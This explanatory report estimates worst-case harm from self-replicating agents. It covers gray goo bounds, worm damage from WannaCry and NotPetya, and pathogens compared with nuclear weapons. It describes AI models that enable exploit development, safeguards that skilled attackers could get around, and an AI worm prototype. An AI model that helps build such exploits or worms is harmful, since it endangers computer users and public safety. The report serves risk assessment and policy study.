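| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Heat also slows some of the earlier doublings, and counting them would roughly double these times. Freitas counts them in his seven-month figure for 27°C but not in the 20-month figure.

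### Why the 20 months is not a physical limit

Freitas chose 12°C because a rise of about four degrees was close to what climate scientists would notice immediately. Machines that copied themselves faster would be noticed sooner, and Freitas concludes that defenders would have enough warning in every scenario he examines. Physics would not keep the machines at 12°C, so if nobody acted on the warning, they could continue until water boiled, and the last doubling would take 12 days.

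Hal Finney, a programmer, made this objection within weeks on an internet mailing list. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), he called the 20-month scenario absurd because it requires machines to eat the whole biosphere while trying to avoid detection. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York before the average temperature had risen by four degrees. He found the seven-month scenario more plausible but thought its machines wasted too much energy. Plants give off only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If the machines gave off 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to three weeks.

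Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same list, identified a more general mistake. Freitas had assumed that a single broken chemical bond would disable an airborne machine, so each one would need a thick shield against ultraviolet light, which would make it larger and slower to copy. Someone trying to prove that such machines could work should make pessimistic assumptions like this, but the assumption is optimistic when calculating how fast they could possibly spread. An upper bound has to assume the best machine that physics allows, and Freitas's paper often assumes a mediocre one.

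Finney also objected that the paper treats detection as the hard part and defence as easy. One proposal is a fleet of 10^21 microscopic inspectors that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that these inspectors would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attacking machines in the paper are less efficient than grass. The attackers could therefore be built long before the inspectors.

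Freitas and Merkle quote Joy calling such a defensive shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They reply that a ban on research would fail, and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Freitas had also recommended defenders that cannot copy themselves, which answers part of Joy's objection because they could not multiply out of control. These are reasonable arguments for studying defences, but they don't show that a defence would work in time.

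Without a working defence, the only upper bound is the total mass of living things. This bound is valid but nearly useless, like using the world's population as a bound on deaths. The scenario also does not qualify as a worst credible case, because nobody has built a machine that can live off the natural environment and copy itself, and the steps in the scenario rely on theoretical designs. The calculation is still a good model for analysing other agents because it gives a separate number for each limit, so critics could see which limits depended on human action.

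### Response time as a ceiling

Defenders can stop an agent before it runs out of hosts. The harm then depends on how large the outbreak is when they notice it, how fast it grows, and how long they take to act. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak at 100 cases, cases double every three days, and an effective response takes 30 days. The outbreak doubles ten times, to about 100,000 cases. If the response takes 15 days, the outbreak reaches only 3,200 cases.

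Better detection helps less than people might expect. If cases double every three days, noticing the outbreak at 50 cases instead of 100 halves the final number, but so does responding three days sooner. If cases double every day, a response that takes 30 days does not limit the outbreak, because 30 doublings of 100 cases would exceed the world's population.

There might be little time to respond in another of Freitas's scenarios, where solar-powered machines floating in the air copy themselves until they block out the sun. Instruments would detect the machines after 1.85 days, when they blocked about 1% of the light. Three and a half hours later, at 2 days, they would block all of it. Dust monitors a million times more sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning.

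The proposed response is to release defensive machines from a million sites, each storing 88 kilograms of them, and sweep the whole atmosphere with microscopic nets. One sweep takes about 24 hours, so the spreading machines would darken the sky before it finished. Their exponential growth would then stop for lack of light, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. In this case, the limit on light would give the response time to work, but only if the defensive machines were already in place, since nobody could design and build 88,000 tonnes of them in a day.

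### Defences that people can copy and defences that run out

Defences also differ in how people get more of them. Software patches, which correct faulty programs, and vaccine designs can be copied, while vaccine doses, protective masks and trained nurses are stocks.

Stockpiles do badly against exponential growth for the same reason that a larger starting quantity helps an attacker so little. If a hospital has enough masks to treat 10,000 patients and its total number of patients doubles every week, buying masks for another 10,000 keeps it supplied for only one more week. Manufacturing can fall behind too. A factory that makes ten million doses a week needs ten weeks to supply 100 million people, and an outbreak that doubles weekly can grow a thousandfold in that time.

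A fixed stock of defensive machines can still contain a self-copying agent if it is ready early. Freitas calculates that the defenders can hold a growing population steady if their mass, as a fraction of the attackers' mass, is at least the time needed to destroy one attacker divided by the time an attacker needs to copy itself. If destroying one takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, one tonne of defenders can hold ten tonnes of attackers. The same defenders cannot hold eleven tonnes, and they fall further behind with every doubling.

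Vaccination also has a helpful threshold. If people mix at random and the vaccine always works, an outbreak shrinks once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is half when R is 2 and two-thirds when R is 3. Defenders therefore don't need a dose for everyone, but they need the doses before most people have caught the disease.

A copyable defence can spread as quickly as a copyable weapon, but only if people install it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Installing a patch takes skilled staff, who have to test it, restart machines and sometimes replace equipment too old to accept it. A shortage of these staff can limit a defence that costs nothing to copy, just as a shortage of operators can limit an attacker with free copies of a weapon.

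Whether a defence is a stockpile or a copyable design also affects how long it lasts. A government has to replace stockpiled masks when they expire, whereas a published vaccine design stays available. However, the pathogen may change enough that the vaccine no longer works.

### What happens when both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that growing investment by both attackers and defenders often helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern it calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

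One model of computer security assumes that a system contains a fixed number of flaws, that attackers and defenders find them at random, and that a flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have not found it. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, attackers will have 1.6 useful flaws on average, because each flaw they find has an 80% chance of being unknown to defenders. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

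Garfinkel and Dafoe describe conditions that are enough to produce this pattern: defenders can win at any point they fully cover, they can eventually cover every point, and attackers can exploit the gaps until then. On a long border, for example, a small army leaves gaps and a large enough one fills them.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors succeed, ten missiles out of 100 will hit the ship, and 100 out of 1,000. More interceptors per missile would help, but a ship can't fill the space around itself with them, partly because they would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore gains when both sides fire more. Swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the space around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

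According to the paper, such effects will probably become more important as conflict becomes more automated, because copying a program costs so little. The paper describes the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding as unclear. More searching could help attackers at first, but defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The result also depends on whether defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

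For worst-case estimates, the model has two weaknesses. It counts a flaw as closed once defenders find it, although many computers may remain unpatched for months. It also measures how well an attacker does on average. An average of 0.1 useful flaws could mean a one-in-ten chance of having one, and one may be enough for a worm if millions of computers share it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work. The vaccination threshold suggests that defenders could reach saturation sooner against pathogens, since they can leave a third of the population uncovered when R is 3. But they would need doses to cover people, and doses can't be copied for free as software can.

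### The lowest ceiling sets the worst case

An agent stops spreading at the lowest limit it faces, so that limit determines the worst case. The estimate is only as sound as the evidence for that limit. In a country of ten million people, the earlier outbreak that doubles every three days can infect at most ten million. With R = 2, the final-size equation lowers this limit to about eight million, and a response 30 days after the first 100 cases lowers it to about 100,000.

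The lowest figure, 100,000, has the weakest support because it assumes a response within 30 days. A census gives the population, and earlier outbreaks of the same disease may give a good estimate of R. But the 30 days might come from a government plan or a practice exercise, and an attacker could slow the response by releasing the agent in several cities. If the response takes 50 days, 100 cases would grow to more than ten million at the same rate, so the response no longer limits the outbreak and the estimate returns to eight million. An assessor who reports 100,000 should therefore also report eight million, the estimate if the response is 20 days late.

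## Estimates of the worst computer worm

Two computer worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, provide most of the evidence on how much damage a worm can do. Both used **exploits** (code that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer) stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

### The 2017 leak

The NSA had used its main Windows exploit for surveillance and counterterrorism for at least five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had NSA hacking tools and tried to auction them. It asked for $560 million but received bids of about $1,000, partly because bidders did not know exactly what they would get and would lose their money if someone else won. In April 2017 the group gave away a collection that included the Windows exploit.

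Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, but many computers still lacked it when WannaCry appeared on 12 May. The worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In around seven hours it infected about 230,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. A security researcher then registered a web address that the worm checked for, which acted as a kill switch and prevented most further damage. North Korea was behind the attack, apparently to raise money.

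Russia released NotPetya in late June to damage Ukraine, where about three-quarters of its roughly 670,000 infections occurred. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It also hit multinational companies, including some in Russia. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but a backup in Ghana survived because a power cut had happened to take it offline.

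*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats the leak as a natural experiment because it suddenly made powerful exploits freely available. Two states used them in hugely damaging worms within about two months. The best available list of major worms includes no other worms from after 2009.

### Stolen missiles

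Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft behind the worm to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). The comparison is right about responsibility, because a government had made a weapon that few others could make and failed to guard it, and civilians suffered when somebody else used it. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, since the flaw was in its own software, but Smith also accepted that technology companies have the first responsibility for security.

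The comparison to stolen missiles is misleading about quantity. Thieves who took ten missiles could fire at most ten, and the military would have ten fewer. The NSA still had its exploits after they leaked, and Russia could use the same code in June that North Korea had used in May.

The comparison also leaves out patches. Microsoft's patch protected any computer that had installed it, however many copies of the exploit existed. Smith wanted governments to report flaws to software companies instead of keeping them for their own attacks. Companies could then patch the flaws and protect everyone who installed the patches, but intelligence agencies would lose exploits they value for spying on criminals, terrorists and rival states.

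### The $50 billion estimate of 2004

Long before the leak, the computer scientists Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson suggested in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) that a plausible worst-case worm could do $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States. They assumed an attacker with a state's resources who wanted to cause as much economic damage as possible. The worm would attack widely used Windows services and carry a highly destructive **payload**, the part that does the damage once the worm is inside a computer.

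The damage model multiplies the number of infected computers by the average cost of each infection, including repairs, lost work and lost data. For example, 50 million infections at $1,000 each would cost $50 billion. The total depends mainly on how many computers share the flaw and how much it costs to clean up after the payload. The model leaves out losses to uninfected businesses that depend on infected ones.

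The 2017 attacks matched the assumptions about the attacker fairly well, because states released both worms and used exploits that another state had made for Windows. But together the worms infected fewer than a million computers.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's cost that explained its method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues (2023) identified eight companies outside Ukraine that reported direct losses totalling $1.8 billion. By comparing those companies' customers with similar unaffected firms, they estimated that the customers had lost $7.3 billion in profits. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

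This estimate could be too high, because rivals may have gained some of the lost sales and some customers may have bought later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

They also made an estimate from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, or about $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of 500,000 infections. Raising the cost per infection for richer countries in proportion to income gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

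The estimate for WannaCry is $1 billion to $4 billion in damage. The high figure assumes that each infection cost about $17,000, as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to each computer. The low figure comes from losses at English hospitals and is a low-confidence estimate. One study put the cost to the English health service at £5.9 million, and the government put it at £92 million. If the world economy suffered in proportion, global damage would be $4.4 billion based on the study's figure and $68 billion based on the government's.

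Damage estimates for earlier worms are even less reliable. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. According to one source, the Melissa worm of 1999 did more than $1 billion of damage, but the man who released it admitted to just over $80 million in a plea agreement. Many of the largest figures come from Mi2g, a security consultancy that kept its method secret and could attract customers with alarming numbers. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, whereas a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise.

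To estimate the damage from a worm, an assessor needs to know what it does to each computer as well as how many it reaches. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million computers. At NotPetya's cost per infection, it would have done $850 billion of damage, so the actual cost per computer must have been far lower.

The estimates also exclude any deaths or injuries from the disruption of hospitals.

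### How extrapolation reaches trillions

Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry had a kill switch, Russia had designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine, and a patch was available before either attack. Halstead and Righetti therefore ask what worst-case versions would have done in 2017.

The first scenario is WannaCry without its kill switch and with no patch available. About 400 million computers ran a version of Windows that it could infect. Before a researcher stopped it, the number of infections was doubling about every 1.2 hours. The table shows the results if that rate continues and damage rises in proportion to infections from an assumed $2 billion.

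| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |

After about 13 hours the worm would have infected all 400 million machines, and the damage would approach $4 trillion, nearly 5% of world output in 2017. But the estimate depends almost entirely on when the calculation stops. Stopping it five hours earlier gives a loss of about $200 billion.

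Part of the mistake is assuming a constant doubling time, but this matters less than it might seem. With the logistic equation from the previous section, the worm would infect half of the 400 million computers after 13 hours and 90% about four hours later. The slowdown matters mainly because it gives people more time to disconnect or patch their computers. Halstead and Righetti think this response makes damage above $200 billion less plausible.

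Damage also rises more slowly than infections. If a company has to shut down once a worm has infected 10% of its computers, infecting the other 90% may add little to its losses. Technicians can reuse a repair method, so cleaning 100 million computers may cost less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million. For these reasons, the authors consider damage above $100 billion less plausible, though they call this a subjective guess.

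There is some evidence that the worm would have spread much further without the kill switch. Kryptos Logic, the security company that monitored the kill switch, claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, and that tens of millions of computers could have been infected without it. The first figure is hard to use because the same computer can be counted more than once. If 20 million computers had been infected, the simple model would give about $170 billion.

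### Two estimates from Ukraine

Another method applies Ukraine's estimated loss, 0.5% of output, to the whole world. World output was about $81.7 trillion, so the loss would be about $408 billion. This estimate again uses the finance minister's unreliable figure, and it assumes that a worldwide attack would hit every economy as hard as NotPetya hit Ukraine, its intended target.

The last of Halstead and Righetti's own methods counts only ruined computers. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had disabled about 10% of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti therefore suppose that a worm destroys 5% of the world's two billion computers, and that each costs $500 to replace. Replacing those 100 million computers would cost $50 billion, although they print $25 billion. Even the higher figure is probably too low because it leaves out lost work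 and data. NotPetya cost $17,000 per infection, 34 times the assumed price of a new computer.

### The insurers' scenario

Insurers estimate the damage differently. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Bashe attack* (2019), written with the insurance market Lloyd's of London and other partners, describes hypothetical ransomware that arrives by email, spreads through a company's network and sends itself to the company's contacts. The researchers estimated how many companies of each size and industry it would infect, how far it would spread inside them and how long they would be unable to work. They then added the losses of those companies' suppliers and customers.

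| Scenario | Share of devices running a targeted system | Infected companies | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 43% | 250,000 | $85 billion |
| S2 | 97% | 501,000 | $159 billion |
| X1, which also deletes backups | 97% | 613,000 | $193 billion |

Of the three scenarios, S1 is the closest to WannaCry, although WannaCry could infect only about 20% of the world's computers. In all three, the worm infects about 15% of the computers at a typical affected company. The researchers thought that a worm could infect little more than 40% of a company's network, but WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, and NotPetya infected the same share at a Ukrainian bank. A worm that does not need anyone to open an email might also reach more companies.

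On the other hand, each infection costs much less than in the extrapolation from WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti calculate a total cost of about $2,600 to $2,800 per computer, assuming 30 million infections in S1 and about 73 million in X1. In *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Lloyd's gives the 30 million figure alongside the $193 billion loss. If both figures belong to the same scenario, the cost is about $6,400 per computer.

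Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have done around $100 billion of damage in 2017. They reached this figure by judgement rather than a formula, giving little weight to the trillion-dollar results and a lot to the Bashe scenarios, which also rest on numbers people chose as plausible. It is still a reasonable worst credible case, because most of the steps had already happened in the two real attacks and earlier worms had reached tens of millions of computers. The weakest part of the estimate is the cost per computer in an attack that large.

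The authors use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for an attack today and call the top a "rough upper bound". The $150 billion figure does not meet this report's definition of an upper bound, because no stated assumption rules out a larger loss. The loss in the X1 scenario is $43 billion higher.

### Shared software and correlated losses

Insurers usually rely on their customers not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer receives about ten claims in an average year, totaling $100 million, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose the losses come instead from a worm that exploits a flaw in a program all 1,000 companies use, and hits all of them once a century on average. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but in the year of the worm the insurer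 owes $10 billion.

The Bashe scenarios show the effect of shared software. Going from S1 to S2 raises the share of devices with a targeted system from 43% to 97% and roughly doubles both the number of infected companies and the total loss. Insuring companies in many countries works well for earthquakes but gives less protection against a worm when the companies all run the same operating system.

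A worm can harm companies that do not use the affected software. The customers of NotPetya's eight large victims lost about four times as much as the victims themselves. Maersk's infection began with one computer in its Ukrainian office that ran a local program. To predict which losses would occur together, an insurer would have to know about such programs and about its customers' suppliers.

Insurance would cover only a small part of the damage. In the Bashe scenarios, claims total $10 billion to $27 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2019), or roughly an eighth of the economic loss. Policy limits hold down the claims, so the amount insurers would pay, like the liability cap for nuclear accidents, is not an estimate of the harm.

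### The survey of experts and forecasters

Halstead and Righetti also asked how much AI could increase the risk. They focus on **elite exploits**, which work without any action by the victim, give an attacker extensive control and affect more than 10 million computers. They consider these the main bottleneck to making a destructive worm. Before 2005, individual hackers often released worms that infected huge numbers of computers, and ILOVEYOU took one person only about two weeks to make. Better security has since made such worms much harder to create.

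The leak is some evidence that exploits are not the only bottleneck. Anyone could download the NSA's tools, but no individual hacker or criminal gang used them to create a worm on the scale of WannaCry. The authors reply that attackers had only about three months before patches made the tools much less useful. They estimate that a professional hacker working alone, who already had an elite exploit, would have about an 8% chance of completing the rest of the work within a year.

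With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters took part in a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. The authors had recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report.

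Respondents considered a scenario in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The paper estimates that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000. Only about five states can almost certainly develop such exploits already.

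The median expert thought the scenario would raise the chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026 to 41%, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster thought it would triple the chance, to 15%. Respondents said that many hackers would gain the ability and that they would be less restrained than governments. Some also expected less skilled attackers to cause enormous damage by accident.

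Estimates of the total annual damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster. The paper considers even the starting figures implausibly high, because damage from the two worms of 2017 averages less than $1 billion a year over 2009 to 2025. Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. Both groups gave about a one-in-1,000 chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion without further progress in AI, and that chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected annual total.

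The survey is more useful for estimating how often major attacks might happen than how large one could be, because it did not ask respondents how much damage a single worm could cause. The researchers calculated expected damage by combining the answers on attackers' skill and willingness with their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack.

### Safeguards and early access

The survey compared unrestricted open-weight release with two other policies. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

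The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual answers varied widely. Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly unskilled attackers, since skilled ones could get around them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would be enough to find and fix so many flaws. Some pointed out that attackers could use the model indefinitely once it became public.

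AI soon progressed faster than the respondents had forecast. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (Halstead and Righetti give different years in their summary and main text). In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

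Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations for defensive work and released only a version with strong safeguards to the public. No single exploit Anthropic has described meets every condition for an elite exploit, because the most powerful one affects software that runs on too few computers. But Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an unrestricted open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach the level in the scenario, and they now consider the forecast dates conservative.

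### Is the worst case higher than in 2017?

A copy of WannaCry would do far less damage today. Even in 2017, Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by it, and security programs have since become better at detecting unusual activity, not just known worms. People also install patches faster. In data from 2008 to 2014, about half of users had installed a typical patch after 100 days. Microsoft said in 2021 that 80–90% of Windows computers had a new patch within a month.

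However, attackers may no longer need a month. WannaCry appeared two months after the patch for the flaw it used, but Mythos produced a test exploit for a newly patched Windows flaw within 31 minutes. Suppose that 400 million computers have a flaw and 85% of them get the patch within a month. An attack on the first day could reach almost all 400 million, compared with 60 million at the end of the month. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise in the first weeks or months after a more capable model appears. They consider the long-run effect unclear, because AI can also help companies find flaws before they release software.

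Their estimates exclude worms that use AI to change their methods after release. In June 2026, researchers announced a prototype that learns as it spreads (Mogensen, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, 2026). Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them protected a computer. An AI worm could look for a different weakness in each device, including a reused password, which no software patch can fix.

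Such a worm might spread slowly. Anthropic's researchers estimate that one living on smart TV boxes and kitchen appliances would take days to copy itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They based this rough estimate on Kimwolf, a network that had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, the worm would take about two months to grow from one device to two million, compared with about 25 hours at WannaCry's speed.

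Two months should be long enough for a company to protect its own network, but many owners of cheap TV boxes never update them, and the worm would have no central switch that defenders could turn off. An infected TV box does much less economic damage than an infected hospital computer, unless the worm uses it to attack something more important. Nobody has shown each step by which an AI worm could do more than $100 billion of damage, so there is no good basis for a higher worst credible case. But the $150 billion figure is not an upper limit on the damage from such a worm, because it comes from scenarios in which the worm's methods stay the same.

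## Pathogens compared with nuclear weapons

Governments have tried to guard the smallpox virus as if it were a stockpile of warheads. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped the last natural outbreak in 1977. The only declared samples of the virus are now in freezers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector, a research centre in Siberia, both authorised by the WHO.

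*The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) recounts how the number of sites holding smallpox samples fell. In 1975, 74 laboratories reported having samples. Three years later, a laboratory accident at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people and killed one. In 1980, the WHO's members urged every country to destroy its samples or hand them over. The WHO had to trust countries to do this because it could not check. By 1983, only two authorised sites remained. When Tucker wrote, the CDC had 451 samples and Vector had 691.

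That inventory is precise, but it gives almost no indication of how much harm a thief could do. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of virus from a tiny sample, so one stolen vial is nearly as dangerous as a hundred. Inspectors also can't prove that no sample has left, because scientists make more virus whenever they work with it and a vial is easy to hide. A senior Soviet official who defected in 1992 said that the Soviet Union had produced several tons of smallpox virus as a weapon. Laboratories have also found forgotten samples, including six in the United States (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*).

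The WHO's members set a 1999 date for destroying the official smallpox samples, later postponed it, and in 2002 put off the decision indefinitely. People who want to keep the samples argue that hidden stocks are the greater danger and that researchers need live virus to develop drugs and vaccines against smallpox. People who want to destroy the samples point to the risk of an accident or a dishonest employee. Tucker notes that the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a respected scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

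### What the horsepox synthesis changed

For years both sides assumed that destroying the samples would be final. Tucker warned that this might soon change, because scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence and were getting better at making long pieces of DNA. News came out in 2017 that a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA for a reported $100,000 or so. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that seems to be extinct in nature, and nobody had synthesized a virus of that family before.

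The news weakened one argument for destroying the smallpox samples and one against. A skilled laboratory might be able to make the virus again, so destruction could no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good or put the virus permanently out of researchers' reach. It would still rule out an accident with the official samples. According to the supporters of destruction whom Tucker describes, it would also have a legal use, because if no country had a legitimate reason to hold the virus, governments could treat anyone who kept or made it as a criminal.

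Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy, warned in the journal Health Security in 2017 that the synthesis had brought the return of smallpox a step closer. His main concern was that if other laboratories routinely made related viruses for vaccines and research, scientists in many countries would acquire the skills to make smallpox, and few rules would stop them.

In the same issue, Diane DiEuliis, Kavita Berger and Gigi Gronvall concluded that such experiments were technically difficult and would remain so after the Alberta team published its work. This difficulty would keep out some kinds of attackers. Much of it lies in **tacit knowledge**, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a written description.

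The two articles conflict less than they first appear to, because DiEuliis and her co-authors were mainly describing who could do the work at the time, while Koblentz was describing how that group might grow. A WHO committee that heard about the project reported that it had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. That is good evidence about laboratories that have studied these viruses for decades, but poor evidence about beginners. The main constraint is skill rather than the $100,000 cost, and the number of people with that skill grows as more are trained.

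### Quantity released and spread

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak was limited to people exposed through the letters. The harm from such an agent rises with the quantity released.

The harm from a contagious agent depends mainly on how well it spreads. The disease in the earlier example infected about eight million people in a country of ten million. If it killed 30% of those infected, as smallpox did, about 2.4 million people would die, however small the initial release.

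A non-contagious agent can be as dangerous as a contagious one. A state that made enough of a non-contagious agent could kill a great many people, but it would have to produce every dose itself, and inspectors could look for the factory. Smallpox is contagious, but doctors had a vaccine long before the accident in Birmingham, and that outbreak stopped at two cases. A future outbreak would be harder to stop because most countries ended routine vaccination after 1980, and most Americans born after 1972 have never had the vaccine.

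### Covid-19 as a benchmark

The best-known comparison between pandemics and nuclear weapons is Kevin Esvelt's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021). Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that any virus able to cause a pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction. He reasoned that a pandemic can kill more people than any one warhead, and that publishing the genetic sequence of a virus that scientists believe could cause one would spread that capability. He also argued that thousands of people have the skills to use it and that a few of them would.

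Esvelt uses Covid-19 as evidence for the comparison with warheads. Countries have reported just over seven million deaths from it, and the WHO estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. In the scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, a 100-kiloton warhead kills about 510,000 people on average, so it would take about 14 such warheads to match the reported toll of Covid-19. It would take about 100 to match the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed more than 50 million people. A much larger bomb on one of the most crowded cities might come close to the toll of Covid-19, so "any nuclear weapon" is slightly too strong, but the premise holds for a typical warhead.

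A pandemic would not necessarily kill more people than a large nuclear arsenal. In the largest war in the famine study, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly. In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt points out that Covid-19 kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects, and asks what would happen if a virus were 10, 20 or 50 times as lethal. Covid-19's seven million deaths multiplied by 50 is 350 million, almost the same as the war's direct toll.

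This multiplication has the same weakness as the extrapolation from WannaCry, because it changes one number and keeps the others fixed. People would take far more care to avoid a disease that killed a third of those who caught it, so fewer would become infected. But the people who run power stations and deliver food might refuse to go to work, which could kill many others. The true figure could be well below or well above 350 million. A death rate this high is possible for a contagious virus, since smallpox can kill 30% of the people it infects, but smallpox also has a vaccine.

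Pathogens also kill more slowly than nuclear weapons. A warhead kills most of its victims within days, before anyone can intervene. Covid-19 killed people over several years, and vaccines were available within a year, so a good response could have prevented many of the deaths.

### Does publishing a sequence spread the capability?

In 2021 Esvelt wrote that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon. He thought this was because people didn't know which viruses would work. Perhaps a few hundred of the millions of viruses in nature could cause a pandemic, but nobody knows which. Leading scientists had already spent well over $100 million searching without finding a credible one, so a terrorist group would be very unlikely to find one by itself. If scientists found one and published the result, however, the group could learn about it from the publication.

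On this view the bottleneck input is a piece of information. Unlike plutonium, it would stop being scarce as soon as somebody published it.

In 2005, researchers published the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had caused a terrible pandemic, and nobody is known to have attacked anyone with it since. This shows that publication doesn't quickly lead to an attack, but it is a weak test of Esvelt's premise. Most people now have some immunity to related strains, and an attacker who expected the virus to fail would have had little reason to try it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt considered the virus unlikely to cause a pandemic today. He was less sure in his 2024 Senate testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, where he said that it might or might not cause one.

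Scientists who search for such viruses hope to prevent outbreaks and to give vaccine developers a head start. Esvelt replies that Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, so an early warning would save almost no design time. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and he argues that early trials wouldn't help much either unless researchers deliberately infected volunteers with many viruses that might never reach humans. His reply is strong on vaccines but weaker on prevention, since knowing which animal carries a dangerous virus could help people avoid it, although other researchers doubt that too.

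Predictions can also be wrong, because a virus that looks dangerous in a laboratory might spread poorly among people. Nobody can find out without an outbreak, and that uncertainty makes a published list of such viruses less useful to both attackers and health officials.

### How many people have the skills?

Esvelt's estimates of the number of capable people differ widely. In 2021 he arrived at 5,000 by starting with the two million people who had earned doctorates in relevant subjects over 30 years, then assuming that one in twenty had some suitable training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough. In 2022 he arrived at 30,000 by starting with 2,500 American doctorates in virology over 20 years, adding at least three times as many from related fields, and tripling the total to cover the rest of the world. The summary of the 2022 paper says only that more than 1,000 people could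 do it.

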